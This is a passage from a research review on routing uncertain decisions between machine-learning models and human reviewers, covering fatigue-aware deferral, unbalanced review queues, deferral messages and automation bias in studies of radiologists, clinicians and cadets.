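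The algorithm therefore can't route each case in isolation. It learns a routing policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions, earning a point for every correct decision, whether the model or the reviewer makes it. The organisation also sets a target for coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides, or 1 minus the deferral rate. For a coverage of about 40%, the paper limits the reviewer's share to between 55% and 65%. Training penalises the algorithm whenever the reviewer's average share is outside these limits, and increases the penalty until the policy complies.

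The paper compares the algorithm with four existing learning-to-defer methods on four sets of images, using a score that is roughly accuracy averaged over all deferral rates. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs in 100 categories, the algorithm scores 74.0 and the best competitor 71.0. On the other three sets, which contain images of colon tissue, images of mouse bone and photographs labelled by emotion, it leads by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

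The lead depends heavily on how fast the simulated reviewer tires. When the methods are trained for the particular fatigue pattern, the lead on CIFAR-100 is 0.8 points for a reviewer who stays above 80% accuracy, 3.8 points for normal fatigue and 5.0 points for rapid fatigue, where accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 time steps. The paper's one curve from real reviewers falls much more slowly. In that curve, taken from a 1997 mammography study, radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The algorithm still beat its competitors when a simulated reviewer followed that curve on the colon images, but no radiologist took part in the test.

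### Following the reviewer's recent record

People don't all tire in the same way. One worker labeling photographs for CIFAR-10H was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much worse. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% between the 100th and 120th photographs and then recovered fully. A curve with one peak and one decline fits the first worker but not the second.

Mou and colleagues keep the comparison rule of learning to defer but let the reviewer's chance of being right vary with time. In their simulations, that chance is the same for every case at a given moment, so the rule amounts to Chow's rule with a band of deferred cases that narrows when the reviewer gets worse and widens when they recover. Tracking the reviewer's accuracy helps only if, for some cases, it is above the model's confidence at some times and below it at others, because otherwise the same routing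 is best all day.

Mou and colleagues estimate the reviewer's current accuracy with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier cases from one case to the next. Its inputs for each case are the case's features and whether the reviewer was right on the last routed case with a known outcome. A simpler version has a separate deferral output for each position in the session and receives no feedback.

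They first tested both versions on photographs, with simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. Ordinary learning to defer reached accuracies of 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9%, and the recurrent version raised these to 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The simpler version did about as well. When the researchers replayed the 200 answers that each worker had actually given, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the last could be due to chance. All three workers were among the 18 with the largest declines in accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about the other 2,553.

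The test on chest X-rays is less realistic. Its fatigue pattern comes from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each preliminary report with the final version checked by a senior colleague. The two versions matched less closely as the working day went on, with a partial recovery around lunch. Mou and colleagues rescaled this pattern to the range of accuracies that radiologists had achieved on the X-ray dataset. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

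With that much drift, the recurrent version raised the system's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a given finding above one without it. Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The result before amplification may matter more to a hospital, since it suggests that ordinary daily variation is too small to justify rerouting cases. However, similarity between reports is only a rough measure of accuracy.

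A third test, on abusive tweets, used invented accuracy curves, one of which fell from 100% to 55% over ten tweets. The recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

### Learning only from routed cases

These algorithms are trained on data that show whether the reviewer would have been right on every case. Once deployed, a system gets this information only for the cases it routes to a reviewer, and only after someone has checked the reviewer's answers. The housing office might discover a wrong approval in an annual audit, and a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals. Either discovery would come too late for the system to adjust to a caseworker's bad afternoon.

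If the system stops sending files to a caseworker who seems tired, it receives no evidence that the caseworker has recovered, and it may never resume. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback. Wu and colleagues' quotas have a similar effect, because every agent keeps receiving cases. In their tests, an algorithm that always acted on its current best estimates did about as well as one that deliberately experimented. Deferring for feedback and using quotas both send some cases to the less accurate decision-maker.

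Wu and colleagues assume that the right answer arrives immediately after each decision. Even so, their algorithm, which had to learn as it made decisions, had a 23% error rate on the tumour images, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had all the outcomes in advance and no quotas.

Feedback mattered surprisingly little in Mou and colleagues' main test. Withholding all of it lowered the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points, because the simulated reviewers followed the same curves in the test as in training, and the network had in effect memorised when each one would get worse. For the reviewer who benefited most from feedback, delivering it only every ten cases reduced its contribution from 0.36 points to 0.15, while recording 30% of outcomes wrongly reduced it to 0.27. This suggests that when a reviewer is changing, outdated feedback is worse than unreliable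 feedback.

Feedback became more useful when reviewers departed from the expected pattern. If a reviewer's accuracy dropped by 15 points for five photographs, feedback added 0.2 to 0.6 points during the drop. But when sessions ran ten photographs longer than in training, the recurrent version did up to 1.6 points worse than ordinary learning to defer for one of the workers.

To use this method, an office would therefore need a long, chronological record of each caseworker's decisions, checked against the correct answers. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only for deferral decisions. The fatigue-aware algorithm avoids the problem by counting cases instead of checking answers. A count is always available and up to date, but it doesn't capture fatigue from other causes, such as poor sleep.

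### When the mix of cases affects the reviewer

A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on which cases the algorithm selects. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, show that deferral methods tend to send people the kind of case that was rare in the training data. They tested three methods on chest X-rays, with 3.2% of the training images in the rarer class. When the methods deferred 10% of images, they sent reviewers between 38% and 48% of the images in that class. The researchers also used images of galaxies, which the model had to sort into smooth and non-smooth, and made one class artificially rare in training. For two of the three methods, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90%.

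They then examined how such a queue affects people. The 226 online participants in their analysis each classified 150 galaxies. Everyone read that an AI model had found it safer or better to involve a human on these images. One group received equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and the third received 90% non-smooth galaxies. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

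Participants did worse on whichever class was more common in their queue. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group. Since the common class made up 90% of an unbalanced queue, this lowered overall accuracy to about 65%, compared with 75% for balanced queues. The study's statistical model showed no overall difference between the groups, but it weights the two classes equally.

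Inattention would normally produce the opposite pattern. Airport screeners, for example, tend to miss dangerous objects because they see so few of them. Pesenti and colleagues think that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced one, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. The analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because accuracy stayed level over the 150 images.

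If the same thing happened at the housing office, caseworkers reviewing a band in which 90% of applicants were eligible could refuse some of them merely because they had approved so many others. The reviewers' advantage would then depend on where the office set the band, and an estimate of it from an evenly mixed set of files would be too high. Pesenti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, warning reviewers that their queue may be unbalanced or including the effect in the deferral algorithm.

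### Language models in place of officials

Experiments on officials are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the officials. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simulates the review of welfare applications. Four open-source language models act as the officials, and a separate set of equations models how they divide their attention and how much they trust the algorithm that advises them.

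The models made 16,070 decisions over 12 runs. When they saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional view, the share of its errors they corrected in routine cases fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Greater accuracy on routine cases made the models rely more on the algorithm in unusual ones, but only when they saw the recommendation first. The shifts in attention did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

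These results are very weak evidence about caseworkers. The many decisions come from only four models, which may behave very differently from officials, and the researchers wrote the equations for attention and trust themselves. The simulation also concerns advice, not routing. The paper calls its findings directional, not estimates of human behaviour. They are mainly useful for suggesting experiments, such as asking caseworkers to write down a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's.

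### Who the reviewers were

| Study | Reviewers in the tests | Data from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mostly classifiers and language models | One person's recorded labels for 200 images |
| *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* | Simulated fatigue curves | One curve from a 1997 mammography study |
| Mou and colleagues | Simulated accuracy curves, plus replayed answers | 200 recorded answers from each of three online workers; a fatigue pattern from trainee radiologists' reports |
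| Pesenti and colleagues | 226 online participants | All answers in the experiment with participants |
| *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* | Four language models | None |

Recorded answers preserve people's real mistakes, including which images they find hard. But the CIFAR-10H workers labelled their photographs before any of these algorithms existed, so each answer stays the same whether the algorithm sends the worker ten photographs or two hundred, and whether or not the worker knows that a model deferred those photographs.

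Simulated reviewers can respond to routing only in the way the programmer chose. In the fatigue-aware tests, accuracy falls with every routed case because the formula is written that way. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. A fatigue curve that resets every night leaves out such long-term changes.

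The simulated reviewers are also equally accurate on every image at a given moment, and their wrong answers are random. This removes the main reason for learning to defer, which is that people and models are good at different cases. This may explain why, in the fatigue-aware tests, dividing the work was no better than using the model or the reviewer alone when the reviewer barely tired, and helped only when the reviewer's accuracy changed during the session.

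In these studies, only Pesenti and colleagues' participants knew that a model had passed them the cases. All of them knew, so the experiment can't show what difference knowing made. Measuring that would require giving the same cases to two groups and telling only one that a model had deferred them.

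## Experiments on handing uncertain cases to people

Bondi and colleagues came close to running that test. They showed people images that a model had deferred and varied whether each image's caption mentioned the deferral. People were more accurate when it did, but the effect was small, and a later experiment with clinicians found a drawback. Other researchers have asked whether people or the model should choose which cases to hand over, and where to set the edges of the deferral band given how people actually behave.

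### Telling people that the model deferred

The images came from Serengeti camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten are empty because heat or wind set off the camera, and conservationists want to discard the empty ones before anyone identifies species. Bondi and colleagues' model answers "animal" or "no animal" for most images and defers about 1% to people. For a project that collects roughly 100,000 images a month, they estimate that people would spend at most 3 hours reviewing the deferred images, compared with about 300 for all of them. On a test set of about 150,000 images, the model deferred 1,297. Its own answers were right for 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

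The 198 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four captions. One caption gave only the image's number, a second added that the model had deferred, a third gave the model's prediction, and the fourth gave both. Participants had read about the model and practised with it, but they didn't know that it had deferred all 80 images.

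People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message, and 61.9% of the time when the caption said only that the model had deferred. Mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, and showing the model's prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because they took a deferral as a sign that the image was difficult, but the researchers did not measure how long people looked at the images.

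If that explanation is right, the effect may be weaker in a real review queue. Only half of the captions mentioned a deferral, so the message marked some images as harder than others. At the housing office, the model deferred every file on a caseworker's desk, so a note saying so would not distinguish one file from another.

Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the model's own accuracy on them would be 50%. They balanced four kinds of image: animals the model had found, animals it had missed, empty scenes it had recognised and empty scenes in which it had reported an animal. This let them compare the effects of right and wrong predictions, but it means that the 12-point gap between 61.9% and 50% does not measure the reviewer's advantage over the model.

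The participants' true advantage over the model was probably much smaller. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. If these rates held for all 1,297 deferred images, participants would be right on about 60% of them and the model on 57.7%. If 1% of images are deferred, a 2-point advantage corrects about two more images in every 10,000.

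The selection also exaggerated the harm from showing predictions. Compared with no message, showing only a prediction made participants 8.7 points less accurate on images the model got wrong and 5.1 points more accurate on images it got right. The net loss is 1.8 points with equal numbers of each, but would be about 0.7 points with the mix that the model actually deferred. Predictions would help overall if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images.

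Wrong predictions had the larger effect because people and the model tended to fail on the same images. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 70% of the images it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so correct predictions could change fewer answers. Participants also followed predictions more when they were unsure of their own answer, as people reviewing borderline cases usually are.

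Bondi and colleagues gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better when the caption mentioned the deferral, although the captions affected them somewhat differently. The team expects the pattern to vary with the task and people's expertise.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that a deferral message can change the kind of error people make. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written descriptions, based on real cases, of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. Such a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician first worked through three cases without AI, then six more with a model's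 scores for the three conditions. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the software replaced scores that were likely to mislead with the words "the model defers to you".

The main analysis covers only the conditions with potentially misleading scores. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision for 62% of these conditions. Clinicians who saw the misleading scores were right on 50%. The deferral message partly reversed this drop in accuracy, but it also led clinicians to leave more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their own practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these conditions may do more harm than treating a condition the patient doesn't have.

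One possible explanation is that clinicians took a missing score beside two visible ones as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". A caseworker who receives a whole file without a recommendation sees no such gap.

The experiment also makes deferral look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the software hid every wrong score and very few right ones. A system in real use can only estimate which of its scores are wrong. The increase in untreated conditions is therefore a more useful finding than the recovery in accuracy.

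In another experiment, telling people that an AI had delegated work to them made little difference. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, Hemmer and colleagues found that delegation improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about it. Pesenti and colleagues describe the comparison group as working on randomly chosen items, so some of the improvement may have come from which items people received. An organisation can't assume that telling reviewers about a deferral will help, and it should check both kinds of error before choosing a wording.

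### Whether people or the model should delegate

In these experiments the software chose which cases people saw. The housing office could instead let caseworkers pass files to the software when they are unsure. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, using 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Participants recruited on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks chose one of ten labels for each photograph. The software was an image classifier developed by Google.

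| Arrangement | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 77.0% |
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the model | 154 | 74.0% |
| Model that delegated to people | 146 | 87.0% |

The delegating model handed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with a review cost of 0.283, and it raised accuracy by 10 points over the model alone. Accuracy stayed above 84% for any cut-off between 65% and 81%. Only three of the 146 participants would have lowered the model's accuracy.

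People who could delegate photographs to the model were less accurate than the model alone. They were more accurate than people who worked without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Among photographs that at least 70% of people could label, they delegated the harder ones more often. How often they delegated the remaining photographs was unrelated to difficulty.

The comparison is not quite fair to the people, because the 87% comes from a simulation. Participants in that group classified all 100 photographs without knowing about any model, and the researchers later replaced their answers with the model's wherever it was confident. The participants' mistakes are real, but nobody worked through a queue of only the photographs on which the model was not confident. Pesenti and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of photographs in such a queue could affect accuracy.

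A second experiment, with 453 participants, tested why people delegated badly. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. People in one group could delegate as they liked. Those in another were advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and in a third group the software enforced that rule.

| Group | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13% | 74.8% |
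| Advised to delegate unless certain | 34% | 76.7% |
| Software enforced the rule | 34% | 77.5% |

People delegated far more once they had a rule, so they evidently didn't mind using the model. But even the enforced rule did no better than the model alone. Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what you know. For the harder photographs, people's average certainty was unrelated to how many of them got the photograph right.

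Participants had some idea of their own limits. In the group that was free to delegate, those who kept a photograph were right 43% of the time when they gave the lowest certainty rating and 87% when they gave the highest. They were weaker at telling one hard photograph from another, which is the judgment that matters most in choosing what to hand over. A housing office that let caseworkers pick the files they felt sure about would be relying on that judgment.

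Experience may not fix this quickly. In a later test with 289 participants, those who saw the right answer and the model's answer after every photograph delegated 12.4% of the photographs, and those who saw neither delegated 12.0%. The test is weak evidence because average accuracy was about 54%, far lower than in the earlier experiments. The researchers attribute the drop to careless work on the platform during the pandemic.

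Fügener and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with lower-resolution photographs, which reduced the model's accuracy to 54%. People working alone were 48% accurate. A model that delegated to them could reach about 63% with the best cut-off, so people could improve the system even though they were less accurate than the model overall.

### Measuring people's accuracy at each score

Fügener and colleagues' rule used one average accuracy for all human answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measured how people's accuracy changes with the model's score, and used the result to calculate the best band of scores for handing cases to people.

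They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. If the software decides the same case alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At a score of 0.8, for example, it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. The best achievable accuracy at score x is therefore

W(x) = max{ V(x), x, 1 − x }

The organisation should automate the case if V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and give it to a person otherwise. This assumes that reviews are free.

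This resembles the comparison in learning to defer. Someone who sees the score can always copy the software's answer, so a person who combined the score perfectly with their own knowledge would never be less accurate than the software. Automation therefore improves accuracy only if people under-respond to the score or use it badly in some other way.

The method relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they have been given, regardless of how the organisation conveys it or which cases it automates. If the organisation hides the individual scores but tells reviewers that 57% of the routed statements are true, their accuracy should be V(0.57). If the assumption holds, researchers can measure V once, with all scores visible, and predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried.

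Agarwal and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. They used GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, to get a calibrated score for each of 41,969 statements derived from Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans recruited through Prolific each judged 30 statements. For each one, they saw the score and a link to a Google search, used a slider to rate how likely the statement was to be true, and then learned the right answer.

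Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the model. But they were more accurate than the model when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69. At a score of 0.5, where the model could only guess, they were right 62% of the time, so V(0.5) = 0.62. Outside that range they were less accurate than the model, even though they could see its score. At 0.81, for instance, V is about 0.79. The best policy is therefore to automate below 0.33 and above 0.69 and send everything in between to people.

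Much of the participants' advantage in the middle probably came from outside information. GPT-4o had no internet access in the experiment, while participants reported using outside sources for 64% of statements.

### Five policies, predicted and observed

The researchers used V to design four policies and predict their accuracy, and included the first stage's arrangement as a fifth. Their trial registry entry, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), includes an amended plan uploaded on 30 August 2024. They ran the second stage in September with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

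| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate outside 0.33–0.69; people see scores for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate outside 0.40–0.67; people see no individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three scores (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

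People judged only the statements routed to them, so the observed figures for the two policies with automation combine their answers with the software's expected accuracy on the rest.

Routing improved accuracy modestly. The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case when they could see the scores. Without scores, people were right on 68.9% of all statements, compared with 73.3% for the model, but giving them the uncertain ones still improved the result.

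Showing people the score on routed statements made almost no difference. The two policies with automation differed by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Scores between 0.40 and 0.67 are weak evidence of whether a statement is true, and V is nearly flat in that range, so people do about as well with an average as with the individual scores. When people decided everything, seeing the scores raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Most of the value of the model's advice was in the confident cases, which routing doesn't send to people.

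The band is narrower when people can't see the scores. For example, the software is right 65% of the time about statements with a score of 0.35. People are slightly more accurate than that when they can see the score. When they can't, they treat these statements like any others in the band and are right about 64% of the time, so the software should decide them.

This result differs from Bondi and colleagues' finding that predictions reduce accuracy on deferred cases, perhaps partly because the two studies presented predictions differently. Agarwal and colleagues showed a calibrated probability, so a participant who saw 0.55 could tell that the prediction was close to a guess. Bondi and colleagues' caption gave only an answer, such as "no animal present", with no indication of the model's confidence.

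The office would also gain little by asking reviewers for their own probability and having software combine it with the score. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best combination would be right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% for simple routing.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the observed accuracy. People who did not see the scores did better than the method predicted, probably because statements that the model was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. This violates the assumption that only the stated probability matters. People who saw the scores did 1.2 points worse than participants in the first stage, perhaps because they had more statements to judge.

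The three-score policy is a harder test because it gave participants a different score for the same statement than the full-disclosure policy did. The method predicted that participants would be right on 73% of low-scoring statements and 79% of high-scoring ones, and they were right on 73% and 78%. Predictions based on their accuracy without individual scores would have been 61% and 74%.

The method also accounts for what people infer from being sent a case. Suppose the software approves only statements that score above 0.58 and sends the rest to people without showing them the scores. A standard deferral calculation, which uses the answers people gave before any routing, predicts that they will be right on 61.2% of the remainder. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3%, because people who know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed will be more willing to answer "false".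 They did not test this policy. Their prediction depends on reviewers knowing the mix of true and false statements, and Pesenti and colleagues' participants, who did not know the mix in their queue, did worse when it was lopsided.

### Effort and overconfidence

Seeing the score made people work less. When participants made all the decisions, they spent 44.6 seconds on each statement with the score and 48.3 seconds without it. They reported using outside sources for 63% of statements with the score and 69% without it. They cut back mainly where the model was confident. Showing a score above 0.75 cut the time by 7 seconds, while showing one between 0.25 and 0.75 cut it by about 1 second, too little to distinguish from zero.

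The drop in effort reduced accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would have been using only what they had found out for themselves. Showing people the model's score lowered this estimated accuracy by 2.7 points for statements the model rated below 0.25 and had no clear effect for the others. Sending people only the statements with middling scores avoids most of this loss.

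Participants' overconfidence in their own information lowered accuracy more than their underweighting of the model's score did. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. In an unplanned analysis, correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the underweighting would have raised it by 0.1. An earlier experiment with radiologists, by a team that included Agarwal and Moehring, had the opposite result, so amateurs and professionals may ignore good advice for different reasons.

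The best policy also used less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. It took about 20 seconds of a person's time per statement, averaged over all statements, including those that nobody reviewed. The policy with hidden scores took 16 seconds because its band was narrower. An organisation that pays its reviewers may well accept losing 0.2 points of accuracy to save a further fifth of their time.

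### What a better model changes

Because V describes people and not the model, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o without running a new experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, access to web search and had it score 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
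| People decide everything and see scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from routing over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (both calculated before rounding). The deferral rate falls by more than two-thirds, and the gain formula implies that the reviewers' average advantage over the model on the routed statements falls from about 5 points to about 3. Sol's scores seldom indicate complete uncertainty, so most of the statements it would send to people have scores near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the model.

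If people had to decide every case, they would be slightly more accurate with GPT-4o's scores in view than GPT-4o alone. With Sol's scores in view, they would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, because they would overrule many confident scores that are usually right.

The recalculation assumes that people respond to a score of 0.5 from Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o, and that they are still right 62% of the time. That seems optimistic. Participants could settle many of the statements GPT-4o was uncertain about with a quick search, which the model could not do. Sol can search the web, so a statement it is still uncertain about after searching is likely to be hard for a person with a search engine too. If so, the true gain would be even smaller than 0.4 points.

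People might also give more weight to a stronger model's scores. This would make them more accurate outside the band and reduce the disadvantage of having them decide every case. Only a new experiment could measure either effect.

The figures for Sol have other weaknesses. The researchers asked it to state a probability, and it often gave round numbers. When they did the same with GPT-4o, instead of reading the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, so the reported figures may understate Sol's accuracy. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12.

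A better model won't necessarily reduce reviewers' advantage this much in every kind of work. In fact-checking, Sol gained access to the source that had given people their advantage. An upgrade would not give the housing office's software the information an employer could provide by phone, so caseworkers could keep their advantage on files that need a call.

### Pay, feedback and workload

Most of these participants were amateurs working for small sums. Bondi and colleagues paid a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes, regardless of accuracy. Fügener and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct label, and Agarwal and colleagues paid 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with accuracy. A caption that makes people concentrate may have a larger effect when they have no financial reason to concentrate already. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were professionals,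 but they were responding to written cases rather than treating patients in person.

Agarwal and colleagues' participants also saw the right answer within seconds of every judgment, so they could learn how far to trust the score and themselves. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback, and V could be quite different for people who have never had their answers checked.

None of the experiments included a caseload. The median first-stage participant in the fact-checking study finished in 44 minutes, with no backlog and no supervisor waiting for results. In the second stage, everyone judged eight statements under each policy, even though the policies with automation would send people fewer than half as many statements as the others. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether reviewers with fewer cases examine each one more carefully, which is a large part of the argument for routing, or what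 happens when an organisation responds to the lighter workload by cutting staff.

Finally, participants had no personal reason to prefer one answer to another. The statements were politically neutral, and nothing as serious as someone's home depended on the answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that participants wanted the same things as the designers, except over how much effort to make. Because participants were paid to match an answer key, they also had no reason to put their own standard ahead of the official one, as a caseworker might.

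## Experiments on how reviewers use machine advice

Many organisations show reviewers the model's recommendation along with the case. Reviewers can then follow it too readily, which is automation bias, or give it too little weight, which is under-response. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same profession.

Whether a reviewer relies too much or too little on advice depends on how good the advice is. Suppose a caseworker at the housing office is right about 75% of files and makes errors independently of the model. On files where the model is right 92% of the time, it is right in 79% of their disagreements, so the caseworker should accept its answer. In the deferral band, where the model is right 60% of the time, the caseworker is right in two-thirds of the disagreements and should keep their own answer. A caseworker who never accepts the model's answer in a disagreement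 is therefore under-responding to advice on the easy files but handling the borderline ones correctly.

The example also shows why a drop in accuracy on cases with wrong advice is not enough to prove automation bias. On the easy files, a caseworker who always follows the model's advice repeats all of its errors, yet their overall accuracy rises from 75% to 92%. To show over-reliance, an experiment has to also count the cases where the advice helped, or give people clear evidence that the advice is wrong.

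### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to a flight simulator experiment in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). It compared people who flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions with people who flew without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those with the computer had a much lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

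The students with the computer made errors of omission, missing problems because the computer raised no alert, and errors of commission, following its recommendations even though other indicators contradicted them.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, compares people's performance on the same events with and without a computer aid. It attributes the errors of omission to having the aid, not to a general tendency toward complacency, but also finds that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error. An aid that is wrong once in a hundred events may therefore be worth having. But the housing office's model is wrong on 40 of every 100 borderline files, so small gains on the other 60 may not make up for the harm from its errors.

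Errors of commission are the main risk when a borderline case reaches a reviewer with a recommendation attached. They are also harder to identify there than in a cockpit, because a caseworker with an ambiguous file may have nothing as clear as the students' instruments to check the recommendation against.

Errors of omission are more likely outside the band, where staff who can reopen automatic decisions may take the lack of a referral as a sign that nothing is wrong. The students took the lack of an alert this way, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have done the same with a missing score.

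Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about causes and remedies. A reviewer may skip the check, do the check but trust the machine anyway, or look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

### Radiologists who follow advice and radiologists who discount it

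Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

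The gap is very large, but all the radiologists saw suggestions, so it combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones and doesn't measure the harm alone. Still, the wrong suggestions clearly influenced even very experienced specialists, and inexperienced readers had less knowledge to check them against.

Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in the same profession and found under-response to machine advice. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made them more accurate, but the probabilities did not on average, even though the system was more accurate than most of them.

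The researchers found two mistakes behind this result. Radiologists gave the system's probability too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. If a shadow on the X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the system, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the radiologist thinks.

The system's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the system was confident, with a probability near 0 or 1, but less accurate when it was uncertain, which is when a deferral band would send the case to a person. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the system or to a radiologist who doesn't see the system's prediction.

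The results of the two experiments are compatible. Radiologists can give advice too little weight on average and still do worse when the advice is wrong, because giving wrong advice any weight moves their judgment away from the correct answer.

### Measuring both errors in one task

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to count both errors among future army officers. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile based on the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

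On the easier images, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make under-response far more common than automation bias.

The second pair of figures is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But each cadet saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice on easier images, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. The analysis includes 516. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many trials in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

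The difference in automation bias is better supported. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. They suggest that military education may explain the difference. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had lived with AI tools for longer.

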